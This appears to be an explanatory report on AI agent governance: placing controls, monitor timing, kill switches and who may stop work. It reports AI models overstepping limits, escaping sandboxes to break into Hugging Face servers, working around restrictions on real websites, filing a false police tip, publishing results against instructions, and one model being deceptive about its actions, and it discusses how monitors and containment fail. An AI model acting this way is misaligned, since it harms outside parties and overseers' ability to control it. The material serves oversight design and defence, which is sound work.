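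This would improve the approval rule for the purchasing agent. Under the tuple as written, the agent might change the supplier after a manager approves a EUR 6,000 order. If the approval covers only one supplier, amount and set of goods, changing any of them sends the order back to the manager.

In the fifth step, the team rates each existing tool as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The fictional bank already has a sound payment service, but nobody has tested it with the assistant, so that connection counts as not yet demonstrated. The bank approves further engineering work but not yet deployment. The "not yet demonstrated" rating is valuable because companies can easily assume that a control that works for human staff will also work for an agent.

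Cuneo and colleagues also grade how independently an agent may act, from level 0, where it only finds and presents information, to level 4, where it coordinates broad tasks under supervision. The grade can differ by action. The purchasing agent would be at level 2 for orders above EUR 5,000, which need individual approval, and at level 3 for smaller ones. But the method takes a lot of paperwork, and Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

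### Who responds when a rule fails

Koch's tuple includes an owner, but the owner may be asleep when something goes wrong. Suppose an update to the supplier directory mixes up some entries one night, and the agent sends 40 small orders to the wrong suppliers. All of them are approved suppliers, and no order or daily total reaches EUR 5,000, so the orders pass every rule.

Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, addresses this problem from the position of an engineering manager. Software teams usually assign responsibility by component, and the team that owns a component is on call for it, meaning that one of its members has to respond to alerts at any hour. Iyer argues that this leaves gaps with agents, because a failure may lie in a sequence of actions or in the handover between two teams. Iyer's proposal names an owner, an alert and a power to act for each of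 five areas. Applied to the purchasing agent, it might look like this:

| Area | Owner | Alert | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as the supplier lookup | Owner of each tool | The tool does something other than its description states | Switch the tool off or fix it at an earlier version |
| Sequence of actions | Owner of the purchasing workflow | The agent's actions go beyond its task | Stop the run |
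| Handover to the accounts team | One person named by both teams | Orders look unusual in size or number | Roll back both systems together and correct the records |
| AI model | Owner of the model | Quality falls | Return to the earlier model after checking the effects |
| Unannounced changes | Owner of change monitoring | A supplier's model, a prompt or a tool changes | Freeze the system |

In the case of the 40 orders, the engineer on call for the workflow would stop the run, and the owner of the lookup tool would restore the earlier version. Neither step cancels the orders. One team can restore its own system, but others have already acted on the faulty output, which Iyer calls rollback asymmetry. The case therefore has to escalate to someone who can deal with the suppliers and any payments the accounts team has made. The company should name that person in advance, because during an overnight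 incident each team can reasonably think the other is responsible.

Iyer's evidence for the framework is limited. Iyer scored how well three hypothetical teams would detect, contain and escalate failures in 15 scenarios. The team that relied on agents had poor coverage in five scenarios, while the other two teams had no scenarios with poor coverage. Assigning owners to that team's tools, action sequences and handovers removed all five gaps. But Iyer had defined the team as lacking those owners, so the result mostly follows from the definition, as Iyer acknowledges. Three engineering managers found the scenarios and categories realistic, which is encouraging but provides little evidence of how common the gaps are.

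### How to test whether a control is in the right place

Koch's paper presents a method and an illustrative case, but no experiment. Koch chose both the five requirements and the criteria, and the requirements fit the criteria neatly. Real policies contain more awkward cases, such as "avoid suppliers with a poor safety record", which depends partly on data and partly on opinion. Koch suggests that future studies measure whether controls ended up in the right layer, because a badly placed rule is a design failure even if it runs perfectly.

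Such a study would first have to test whether different people place the same requirement in the same layer. Koch and Wellbrock say that this still needs testing for their four questions. Research on a related task gives some reason for concern. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human reviewers agreed only 65% to 74% of the time on whether an agent had complied with a policy.

Writing out the conditions seems to help reviewers agree. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three reviewers went back to 35 disputed judgements about regulations, this time with a written statement of when each duty applied and what it required. Pairs of reviewers then agreed with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement. This supports Koch's second step, since the tuple makes a team write down the same kind of detail, but it doesn't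 show that people would agree on the layer.

Everyone could agree and still be wrong, so the study would also have to test the same requirement in different places. It would need to count the harmful actions that a later check caught too late and the legitimate actions that a runtime rule blocked. It should also record delays and the burden on reviewers. Independent experts would then judge whether the company had met the original duty, without knowing which controls it had used. Otherwise a narrow rule could look best simply because it is easy to pass.

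In a simulation in *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), an agent placed 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs, under a rule that orders above EUR 50,000 need approval. About 27 large orders per run went through without approval when checks ran only afterward, and none did when a gate checked orders first. The system with the most complete set of controls referred about 160 of the 1,000 orders to a person, so approval rules can quickly take up much of a manager's time.

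That system also allowed fewer breaches of a daily spending limit than ordinary policy as code (about 99 per run instead of 937), but only because it slowed spending after the limit was crossed. Besanson expects that policy as code with the same response would do about as well. The simulation assumed that software could apply each rule perfectly, and it included no vague requirements such as fair ranking. It therefore supports checking precise rules before an action, but doesn't show how to handle vague ones.

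*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends introducing a gate in stages, which lets a company test which rules can be automatic. At first the software only records the agent's actions. It then identifies which actions it would have blocked, and reviewers compare those decisions with existing practice. The company next turns on the clearest rules, and adds others once it understands the errors and the workload. If reviewers keep overturning a rule's decisions, the rule probably belongs in another layer.

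This trial can't fully predict how an agent will behave once a gate starts to block it. Ray shows that records from an agent without a gate may not reveal how well the gate will perform. A purchasing agent that never split an order during the trial might start doing so after the gate first blocks it, so the company has to keep checking after it switches the rule on.

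## Whether a check runs early enough to prevent harm

A safety rule does little good if the harm happens before anyone applies it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required most safeguards only before deployment, which made sense as long as a model under development couldn't hurt anyone outside the company. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that such a model could. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the break-in was like a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

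Whether an after-the-fact check can still prevent harm depends on how long each step takes, and three incidents from 2026 give some idea of that:

| Incident | Stage | Time to alert | Time to human response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July | Internal evaluation | 11 days after the models regained internet access | Staff began stopping the runs the same day | Break-in at Hugging Face |
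| OpenAI model, September | Training | 12 minutes | 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert, about two and a half hours more to stop the run | Questions sent to an outside chatbot |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, July | Evaluation or internal use | About two months to detect and report | Included in the two months | False tip to the police |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI never intended to release this model, so a check before public release would not have run on it.

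There were several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that models in training had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cyberattack evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff did not think stopping the run was necessary and advised against it. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised internal service offline, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed the evaluations two days later. The models were back on the internet the next day.

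The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models carried out much of the attack within 13 hours, so even a daily review could have come too late.

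OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It also had another check that might have helped. In its coding product, Codex, a second model can review any action that needs extra permissions and block it before it takes effect. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the July records, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

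OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to remove a filter that refuses hacking tasks, but not to leave out a check on actions against other companies, since the test didn't require the models to attack anything but the assigned target.

### The August pause and the September escape

OpenAI responded by halting many research jobs, including reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, which it paused for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. The company also set a 30-minute limit for the system to alert staff after detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause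 the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, soon after the new limits were introduced, a model in training got a reply from a chatbot on the live internet at 09:50. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports that a top-priority alert went out at 10:02, a person acknowledged it at 10:05 and the run ended at 12:34. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:32, so it continued for roughly two hours too long.

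The run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The consequence was minor because the model only sent the chatbot another 18 questions, most of them about its research task. A model that had used those two and a half hours to attack another company could have done serious damage.

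OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected the access. The August work had not found the gap, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient.

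OpenAI gave up training that model and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also added two independent blocks on internet access, either of which would have prevented the September escape.

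OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a job. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a central system that ends a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system shortens only the last step, because someone still has to give the order.

### Actions that came to light weeks later

The Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. In a fuller account published on 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all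 its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). If Anthropic had noticed the tip within an hour, it could have phoned the police before a detective spent any time on it. A more convincing tip might have led the police to question an innocent person during those two months.

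OpenAI was slow to report similar events. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one incident, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Transformer found that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose another case, in which a model published its own test results against instructions.

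### Why a replay is weaker evidence than a live test

Business Today reports that in OpenAI's October replay of the July incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. That is plausible, because if they had followed the August rule, the run would have ended more than a day before the break-in.

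OpenAI knew about the July incident before the replay, and in August it acknowledged using hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. If the October system kept those improvements, the replay was an easier test because the monitors had already been improved to find that behaviour.

The recording also can't change in response to the monitoring. The July models were relatively easy to catch because they often wrote down what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI says it designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. If a future model hid them anyway, the monitors would have to rely more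 on its actions and on signs in its internal activity.

Most importantly, a replay doesn't test whether staff would have acted on the alert. In June, they had a real alert about the same evaluation and let it continue. In September, they acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the run still went on for hours. A replay of one known incident also doesn't show how many false alarms the system raises on an ordinary day, and staff who get dozens of them may take longer to react to a real alert.

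The 30-hour margin applies only to Hugging Face. On 9 July, two days before the break-in there began, one of the models took control of an application that another company's customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. That customer would have had a shorter margin, if any.

The September incident is better evidence because the monitors had to find something that nobody had pointed out to them, but it is a single case, and one they caught. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI's later review found similar earlier attempts, some of which its security systems had not detected properly. The 12-minute delay is therefore not an average for all escapes.

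OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environment, which it describes as a test of its containment. It could also test the response by staging an escape during an ordinary run, without warning the staff on call, and measuring how long they take to stop it. Outside evidence would also help. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that nobody had published an independent validation of the replay. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its monitoring, with a focus on its largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro.

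### When a 30-minute delay is acceptable

An after-the-fact check can prevent lasting harm if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the damage is permanent

OpenAI's 30-minute target for an alert covers only part of the left-hand side, because the clock starts when the monitoring system picks up the problem. For frontier training runs, a reviewing model checks an agent's work at the end of each turn, and also whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. In the worst case, the steps would then add up like this:

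- up to 30 minutes until the next check
- up to 30 minutes until the alert
- up to 30 minutes for staff to decide
- up to 35 seconds to stop the job

The total is about an hour and a half if everyone meets the targets. In September, two hours and 44 minutes passed between the chatbot's reply and the end of the run, even though the alert came quickly.

Suppose an agent deletes an important test from a private copy of a company's code one evening, and the change reaches the product only when an engineer accepts it the next morning. If staff stop the agent within an hour and a half, they can restore the earlier copy and lose only an evening's work. Checking after the fact is fine here, and requiring a person to approve every edit would make the agent nearly useless.

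Now suppose that the agent publishes customers' private records on a public website at six. A stranger could download them a minute later, and deleting the page at half past seven wouldn't remove that copy. This action needs a blocking check, such as a rule that nothing leaves the company's network without approval. Waiting 30 minutes for approval would delay the agent but wouldn't harm the customers. A similar leak happened in July, when some of OpenAI's agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

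An action can also become harder to reverse over time. If the code in the first example went straight into a training run at seven, restoring the file would no longer be enough, because staff would also have to find out what the run had done with it. A developer should therefore put the blocking check at the last point where it can still undo everything easily. For the code, that point is when it leaves the private copy. For an agent that should have no internet access, it is the edge of the isolated environment, because the developer doesn't control anything beyond it.

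A middle course is to have the monitor pause the work first and a person decide afterwards. OpenAI introduced this for internal use of its long-running model in July. The monitor can pause a session when the model seems to be getting round a restriction, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. This lets the monitor act without waiting for a person, but it sometimes interrupts work needlessly. IT Brief New Zealand reports that, in a small replay of earlier cases, the revised safeguards caught far more of the model's misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated the incidents they missed as low severity. For the reasons above, this is only modest evidence.

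### What earlier checks cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If a set of tests normally uses 1,000 chips, monitoring them would take about 200 more. The company won't bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but it can't use the extra chips for research.

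The stricter isolation has also caused what OpenAI described in August as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the time. The two pauses took up about 25 days, a third of the time between the July incident and 1 October. They did not cover exactly the same work, but this is a serious loss for a company in a close race with its competitors. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, though it has since postponed its next generation of models.

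Much of this harm resulted from checking too late. OpenAI had to rebuild a research cluster, shut down a family of models and pause its experiments while it moved them to new environments. It also faces a lawsuit from California, in which the attorney general counts the break-in as one of 80 incidents that involved a "loss of control". Hugging Face was harmed as well, although it had no part in the decision to run the tests without monitoring.

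Using a fifth more computing power seems reasonable if it prevents even one such incident a year. The case for it is weaker if monitoring only detects escapes. In September the monitors worked, but OpenAI still had to pause because the containment had failed. The company would have saved more time if the two blocks it added afterwards had been there from the start, and simple network blocks need much less computing power than a second model that reads everything the first one does.

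### The case for lighter checks early in development

A developer can't review every experiment as fully as it reviews a product, because it may train many small or half-finished models and soon discard most of them. Some faults also don't need to be fixed right away. A half-trained model that gives rude answers harms nobody as long as only its builders see them, and further training may remove the fault anyway.

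OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions for tracking a capability, one of which is that its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The same condition can help developers decide which checks to run early. During training, they would look for attempts by the model to reach the internet, other people's systems or the developer's own security controls, and leave tests of tone and general accuracy until later.

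Early checks can also take few resources. For many jobs, OpenAI first uses small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious cases to reviewers that take more resources. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers passed, in case they missed something. For frontier training runs, OpenAI skips the classifiers and sends activity straight to a reviewing model. This is sensible because the most dangerous work gets the more thorough check.

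One light check at the start of a run is not enough, however. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who argues that a long task can create new risks as the model gains abilities. Whenever that happens, the developer should reassess the model's abilities and tool access, and decide whether to let the task continue.

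The developer also has to decide which models to check. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July incident. But sending a false tip to the police takes very little skill, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. A model's access matters as much as its ability, so even a weak model should get at least a light check if it can act on the live internet.

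Such a check might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer could adopt a simple rule that if a model reaches the internet without permission, the run stops until someone has found out how. The rule needs no advanced monitoring, and OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem by late May. Applying the rule then would have stopped the work more than six weeks before the attack.

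## Whether those who find a problem can stop the work

An early warning can prevent a problem only if someone who understands it can stop the work or quickly reach someone who will. In most companies, the engineers and testers who first see a fault have to persuade a manager to act on it. Assigning someone to carry out a safety check doesn't solve this, because that person's job may end with a report, as it did for the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

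### A simulated lender with four roles

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined whether the NIST framework leads to decisions or only to paperwork. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, play four people at a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner, who works most closely with the AI system.

Each character dealt with one of two systems. The first is a bounded model that scores the risk of lending to an applicant. The second is an assistant built on a language model, which helps human underwriters assess applications and write up their reasons. The characters also faced one of three hard cases:

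- a borderline decision against an applicant, with a weak justification
- lending patterns that seem to disadvantage a legally protected group, with no clear cause
- staff who have drifted from the intended workflow and rely too heavily on the system

The model generated five responses for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in total. Every prompt included the NIST framework and a request for the character to propose measures, describe who would have to authorise them, connect them to the risk and name their limits.

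A language model then scored the responses from 0 to 2 on several measures. Two cover local work, meaning whether the character turns the framework into tasks that suit the role and identifies who is responsible for what. A third covers whether the work is useful to people at a different level of the company. A fourth, authority connection, covers whether the warning reaches someone who can make changes and whether the decision gets back to the people who must carry it out. The overall score for these four measures is the lowest of the four scores, so an excellent monitoring plan scores badly if it never reaches a decision-maker.

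All 120 responses got full marks for local work. The roles differed only on the measures that depend on other people:

| Responses rated strong | Enterprise executive | Line executive | Middle manager | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to another level | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Authority connection | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Overall score | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

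Simons and Broniatowski also asked whether each response would plausibly reduce a risk through a concrete mechanism that made harm less likely or less severe. Only 17 of 60 responses for the risk model and 5 of 60 for the assistant met this standard. The lender can correct the risk model by, for example, changing a threshold. The assistant influences which facts an underwriter notices and how they explain a refusal, and no single setting controls that influence.

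The difficulty is clearest in the third hard case, where underwriters relied too much on the assistant. Sixteen of 20 responses applied the framework to the system as staff really used it, but none plausibly reduced the risk. The characters could describe the drift but had no way to reverse it.

### How much the simulation proves

Language models played every role and scored the answers, so the results may reflect how their training data portrays executives and engineers. Simons and Broniatowski leave tests with human teams and several raters to later work, and present their scores as a way to develop theory, not as a validated measurement.

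The contrast between the roles also comes partly from the set-up. A character with the power to suspend a system can write "I will suspend it" and score high on authority connection, while a system owner can only recommend suspension. Simons and Broniatowski accept that the executives did not reason better. The figures of 30 and 3 therefore illustrate the split between knowledge and authority, but they don't measure its size in real companies.

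The simulated executives had another advantage because the prompt told them about the problem, while a real executive may never hear of it. The simulated staff also knew who held which decision rights, which real employees often don't. But a real system owner may know an executive personally and get a decision with one phone call, and the simulation could easily miss this.

The finding about local work is more useful in practice. If every character can produce sensible controls and documents, a company can't assume from those documents that anyone will act on a warning. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that NIST's guidance should connect each activity to the decision it improves, the person who interprets the result and the authority needed to respond.

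### Who can pause a model at a frontier developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked at what frontier developers publish about these powers. They modelled a generic developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code, and based it on laws and on public documents from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then applied three methods for analysing the safety of complex systems:

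- **Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis** lists who controls what and how they learn the results, and records any missing entry.
- **Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis** asks what happens if someone gives an order wrongly, too late or not at all.
- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method** asks how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even though nothing has failed.

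The first method produced a list of 21 control relationships. In four of them, the public documents named nobody to perform the action:

- keeping the rules on the model's access to sensitive internal resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

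SB 53 makes the summaries and the incident reports legal duties, so outsiders have a particular reason to ask who performs them.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive-level safety officer can approve temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete, but the documents make nobody responsible for withdrawing that approval. The paper's list also gives the officer general power to authorise or restrict the scope of deployment, which narrows the gap somewhat. But the list includes no channel through which the officer learns how a deployment is going, so even an officer with every power needed to end it might not know there was a reason to.

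None of this proves that a developer lacks these roles. A company may have an employee on call with full power to pause a model and not disclose it. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model in July 2026, so somebody there could restrict a deployment as well as expand it. Carlucci and colleagues also distinguish undisclosed roles from absent ones, and describe their results as gaps in the public record.

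The study's model also combines several companies, and other analysts might have drawn it differently. The study relies on documents from before the incidents of summer 2026, and OpenAI has since published rules on who can halt a training run. It is therefore better evidence of what an outsider could verify in early 2026 than of who holds these powers now.

### When a review of AI-written code comes too late

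Within a single check, the person or system that finds a problem may also lack the authority to stop the work. At the generic developer, an AI agent writes some code and an engineer submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's shared code. A human reviewer accepts or rejects the change. Separately, an automated monitor examines the agent's session for suspicious behaviour and gives it a risk score.

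The monitor starts only after the session ends, and Carlucci and colleagues put the delay before a human review at about 30 minutes. The reviewer may have accepted the change by then. In that case, the reviewer, who could have rejected the code, decided without the monitor's warning, and the monitor had no way to block the code itself. Other automated systems may already have used the new code, so rejecting it later won't undo everything.

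The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to look for evidence that it is right. This can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

A developer could fix the timing by holding each change until its score arrives. Carlucci and colleagues similarly propose slowing the agent down or storing its output whenever oversight falls behind. A half-hour wait would annoy engineers who make many small changes, so a developer might hold only changes to code that affects security, training or the monitors. Reviewers could also read the code before the explanation, which would take no extra work.

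These findings come from reasoning about public descriptions, not from watching engineers at work. Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how often a score arrives after the decision. A developer could easily find out by comparing the times of scores and decisions in its own records.

### From first warning to correction

Suppose a bank uses a lending assistant like the one in the simulation. An engineer who maintains it notices that underwriters now accept 90% of its draft refusals without changing a word, up from 60% at launch. The warning has to travel up to someone who can act, and the decision has to travel back:

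| Step | What should happen | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The engineer sees that the figure has risen | It rose slowly, so everyone has got used to it |
| Report | The engineer tells the lending manager | Each of them assumes that the compliance team is already watching |
| Interpret | The manager checks 50 refusals and finds 12 with reasons that the applicant's file doesn't support | The manager passes on only the 90%, which sounds like a success |
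| Decide | The head of lending suspends draft refusals | The decision waits for a monthly committee, or for the end of a busy quarter |
| Carry out | Engineers switch the function off | Some branches keep using a saved copy of the old version |
| Correct | Underwriters reconsider the 12 refusals and write their own reasons from then on | The order mentions only the software, so underwriters copy old drafts |
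| Confirm | The engineer checks a new sample and reports the result | Nobody has told the engineer what the head of lending decided |

Several of these obstacles come from Carlucci and colleagues' list of 35 general failure patterns, including gradual acceptance of warning signs, diffused responsibility, slow procedures and old permissions that remain after a policy changes.

Delay at the decision step can do damage. If the assistant drafts 40 refusals a day and the manager's sample is typical, about ten a day have unsupported reasons. Waiting three weeks for the committee would add roughly 144 such refusals.

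The manager's role in interpreting the figure is easy to overlook. The engineer's number means little to the head of lending, who needs to know that the bank may be refusing people for reasons nobody has checked, and that suspending the drafts would stop it. The engineer may not know enough about lending law to explain this without help.

Answering employees who report a problem matters as much as letting them report it. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined let employees report worrying behaviour by a model, but describe no channel for answering them. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly provide one. According to 卜, the company should publish regular internal updates while it investigates a serious incident, and staff can apply to see the original records.

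People who saw a fault can also judge whether a repair is good enough. When OpenAI tested the new safeguards for its long-running model, it rated the misbehaviour that the safeguards missed as low severity. OpenAI describes one such case, in which the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. The attempt failed, but those employees might have rated it as more serious.

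In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further, so the finding went back to the people who could fix it. However, OpenAI gave up relatively little by cancelling, because the previous version was less than a month old and customers could keep using it.

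### Ways to connect a warning to a stop

The most direct remedy is to let the people who receive the warning halt the work. OpenAI moved in this direction when it gave each senior reviewer a veto over a training run. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had criticized the company's first framework for having no veto points and for treating a decision to halt like a decision to proceed. It argued that a risky deployment should need agreement from all four groups involved.

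A veto at a review meeting is little help when a problem appears in the middle of the night. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August is more useful then, because it puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue, who must prove that the alarm is false. But OpenAI sends the alert to the safety, security and research teams, and the published rule doesn't make any one of them responsible for the decision, so each team could wait for another. It would be better to name one person on each shift who must decide, and let the others pause the run if that person doesn't answer.

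A board committee is too far from the work for this kind of decision, though it can be a good check on a release. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. The committee is publicly named as having authority to stop a release, but that authority wouldn't have covered a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

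Automatic stops remove the need to find anybody. OpenAI's Control Room, the central system that can cut off a job's output, works like this, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an identity number from Control Room.
2. The job sends that number whenever it needs output from a model.
3. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
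4. If a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the job gets no more output.

If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. This is a sensible default for research, since an agent that disabled the system would also cut itself off. OpenAI also enforces the stop where the model runs rather than relying on each research team's code, which changes often. Research jobs that use agents must be linked to an approved safety case, so if someone finds a flaw in one, the company should be able to identify the affected jobs quickly.

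Either a researcher or a monitor can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The rest of the research job may continue without the model. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. The company has reason to test Control Room regularly, because the automatic stop it relied on in September failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

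An automatic stop works best when its trigger is clear, such as a model reaching the internet. Whether underwriters trust the assistant too much is too unclear to trigger a stop without much argument. The bank could set an alert for when underwriters accept more than 80% of drafts unchanged, but a high figure might also mean that the drafts are good, so somebody would still have to read a sample.

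A deadline may work better in such cases. The bank could give the lending manager two days to assess the engineer's warning before it goes to the head of lending. The deadline has to apply to the decision, not only the reply. In September, OpenAI's staff acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the run continued for hours. A timer that stopped the run unless somebody recorded a reason to continue would have kept it from going on without a decision.

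The easiest remedy is to publish who holds each power. Without naming individuals, a developer could state that the safety engineer on call may pause any internal deployment and that only the head of safety may restart it. Employees would then know whom to contact, and an auditor could check whether the engineer has the technical access needed to pause a deployment.

A company could name an officer whom everyone ignores, so Carlucci and colleagues also want figures on the time between an alert and an intervention. Developers would publish summaries and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence, because details of what the monitors miss could help an attacker. If the published roles looked good but a typical intervention took two days, the auditor would know to ask why.

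### The case against giving many people the power to stop

Each additional person who can stop the work may catch a fault that the others missed, but may also stop it by mistake. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of stopping a run, then:

chance that at least one of them stops it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe run and a 20% chance of recognising a dangerous one. These rates are invented, but they show the trade-off:

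| People who can stop the run | Chance of stopping a safe run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | Almost 100% |

Going from three people to ten is clearly worthwhile here, but going from ten to fifty catches only a few more dangerous runs and interrupts almost four times as many safe ones. Colleagues share information and influence each other, so extra people would add less protection in practice than the formula predicts.

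After several needless stops, people are less likely to order or obey the next one. Carlucci and colleagues list this loss of trust among their failure patterns. They report that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents led to about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity in five months, or six or seven a day. If every escalation had stopped a job, researchers would soon have looked for ways round the system.

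Stopping can also cause damage. An agent stopped after deleting an old database but before creating the new one would leave the company with neither. If a bank shut down its whole lending system because of a fault in the assistant, applicants would be kept waiting for decisions that had nothing to do with the fault. An executive is more likely than an engineer to know about such consequences, so an engineer who sees the fault first may not know enough to decide well whether to stop.

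Giving many people the authority to stop work can also weaken accountability. If fifty people could have stopped a harmful run, each can say that someone else was better placed to do it. Executives could likewise blame an engineer who had the power to stop it but feared losing a promotion. The right to stop work is of little use to junior staff if their managers punish them for delays.

These objections count against giving everybody unlimited power, but not against a short, narrow pause. At the bank, the engineer could have the right to switch off draft refusals for two days while the rest of the assistant keeps running. Underwriters would write their own reasons, as they did before, and a mistaken pause would take up some of their time. The head of lending would still be responsible for the decision that follows. The engineer would only need to record an honest reason for concern, without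 proving the fault first.

The bank would also have to decide in advance what happens if the head of lending does nothing within the two days. For draft refusals, the function should stay off, because people can do the work without it. For software that blocks stolen credit cards, keeping it off could harm customers more than the original fault, so the safer default might be to return to an earlier version.
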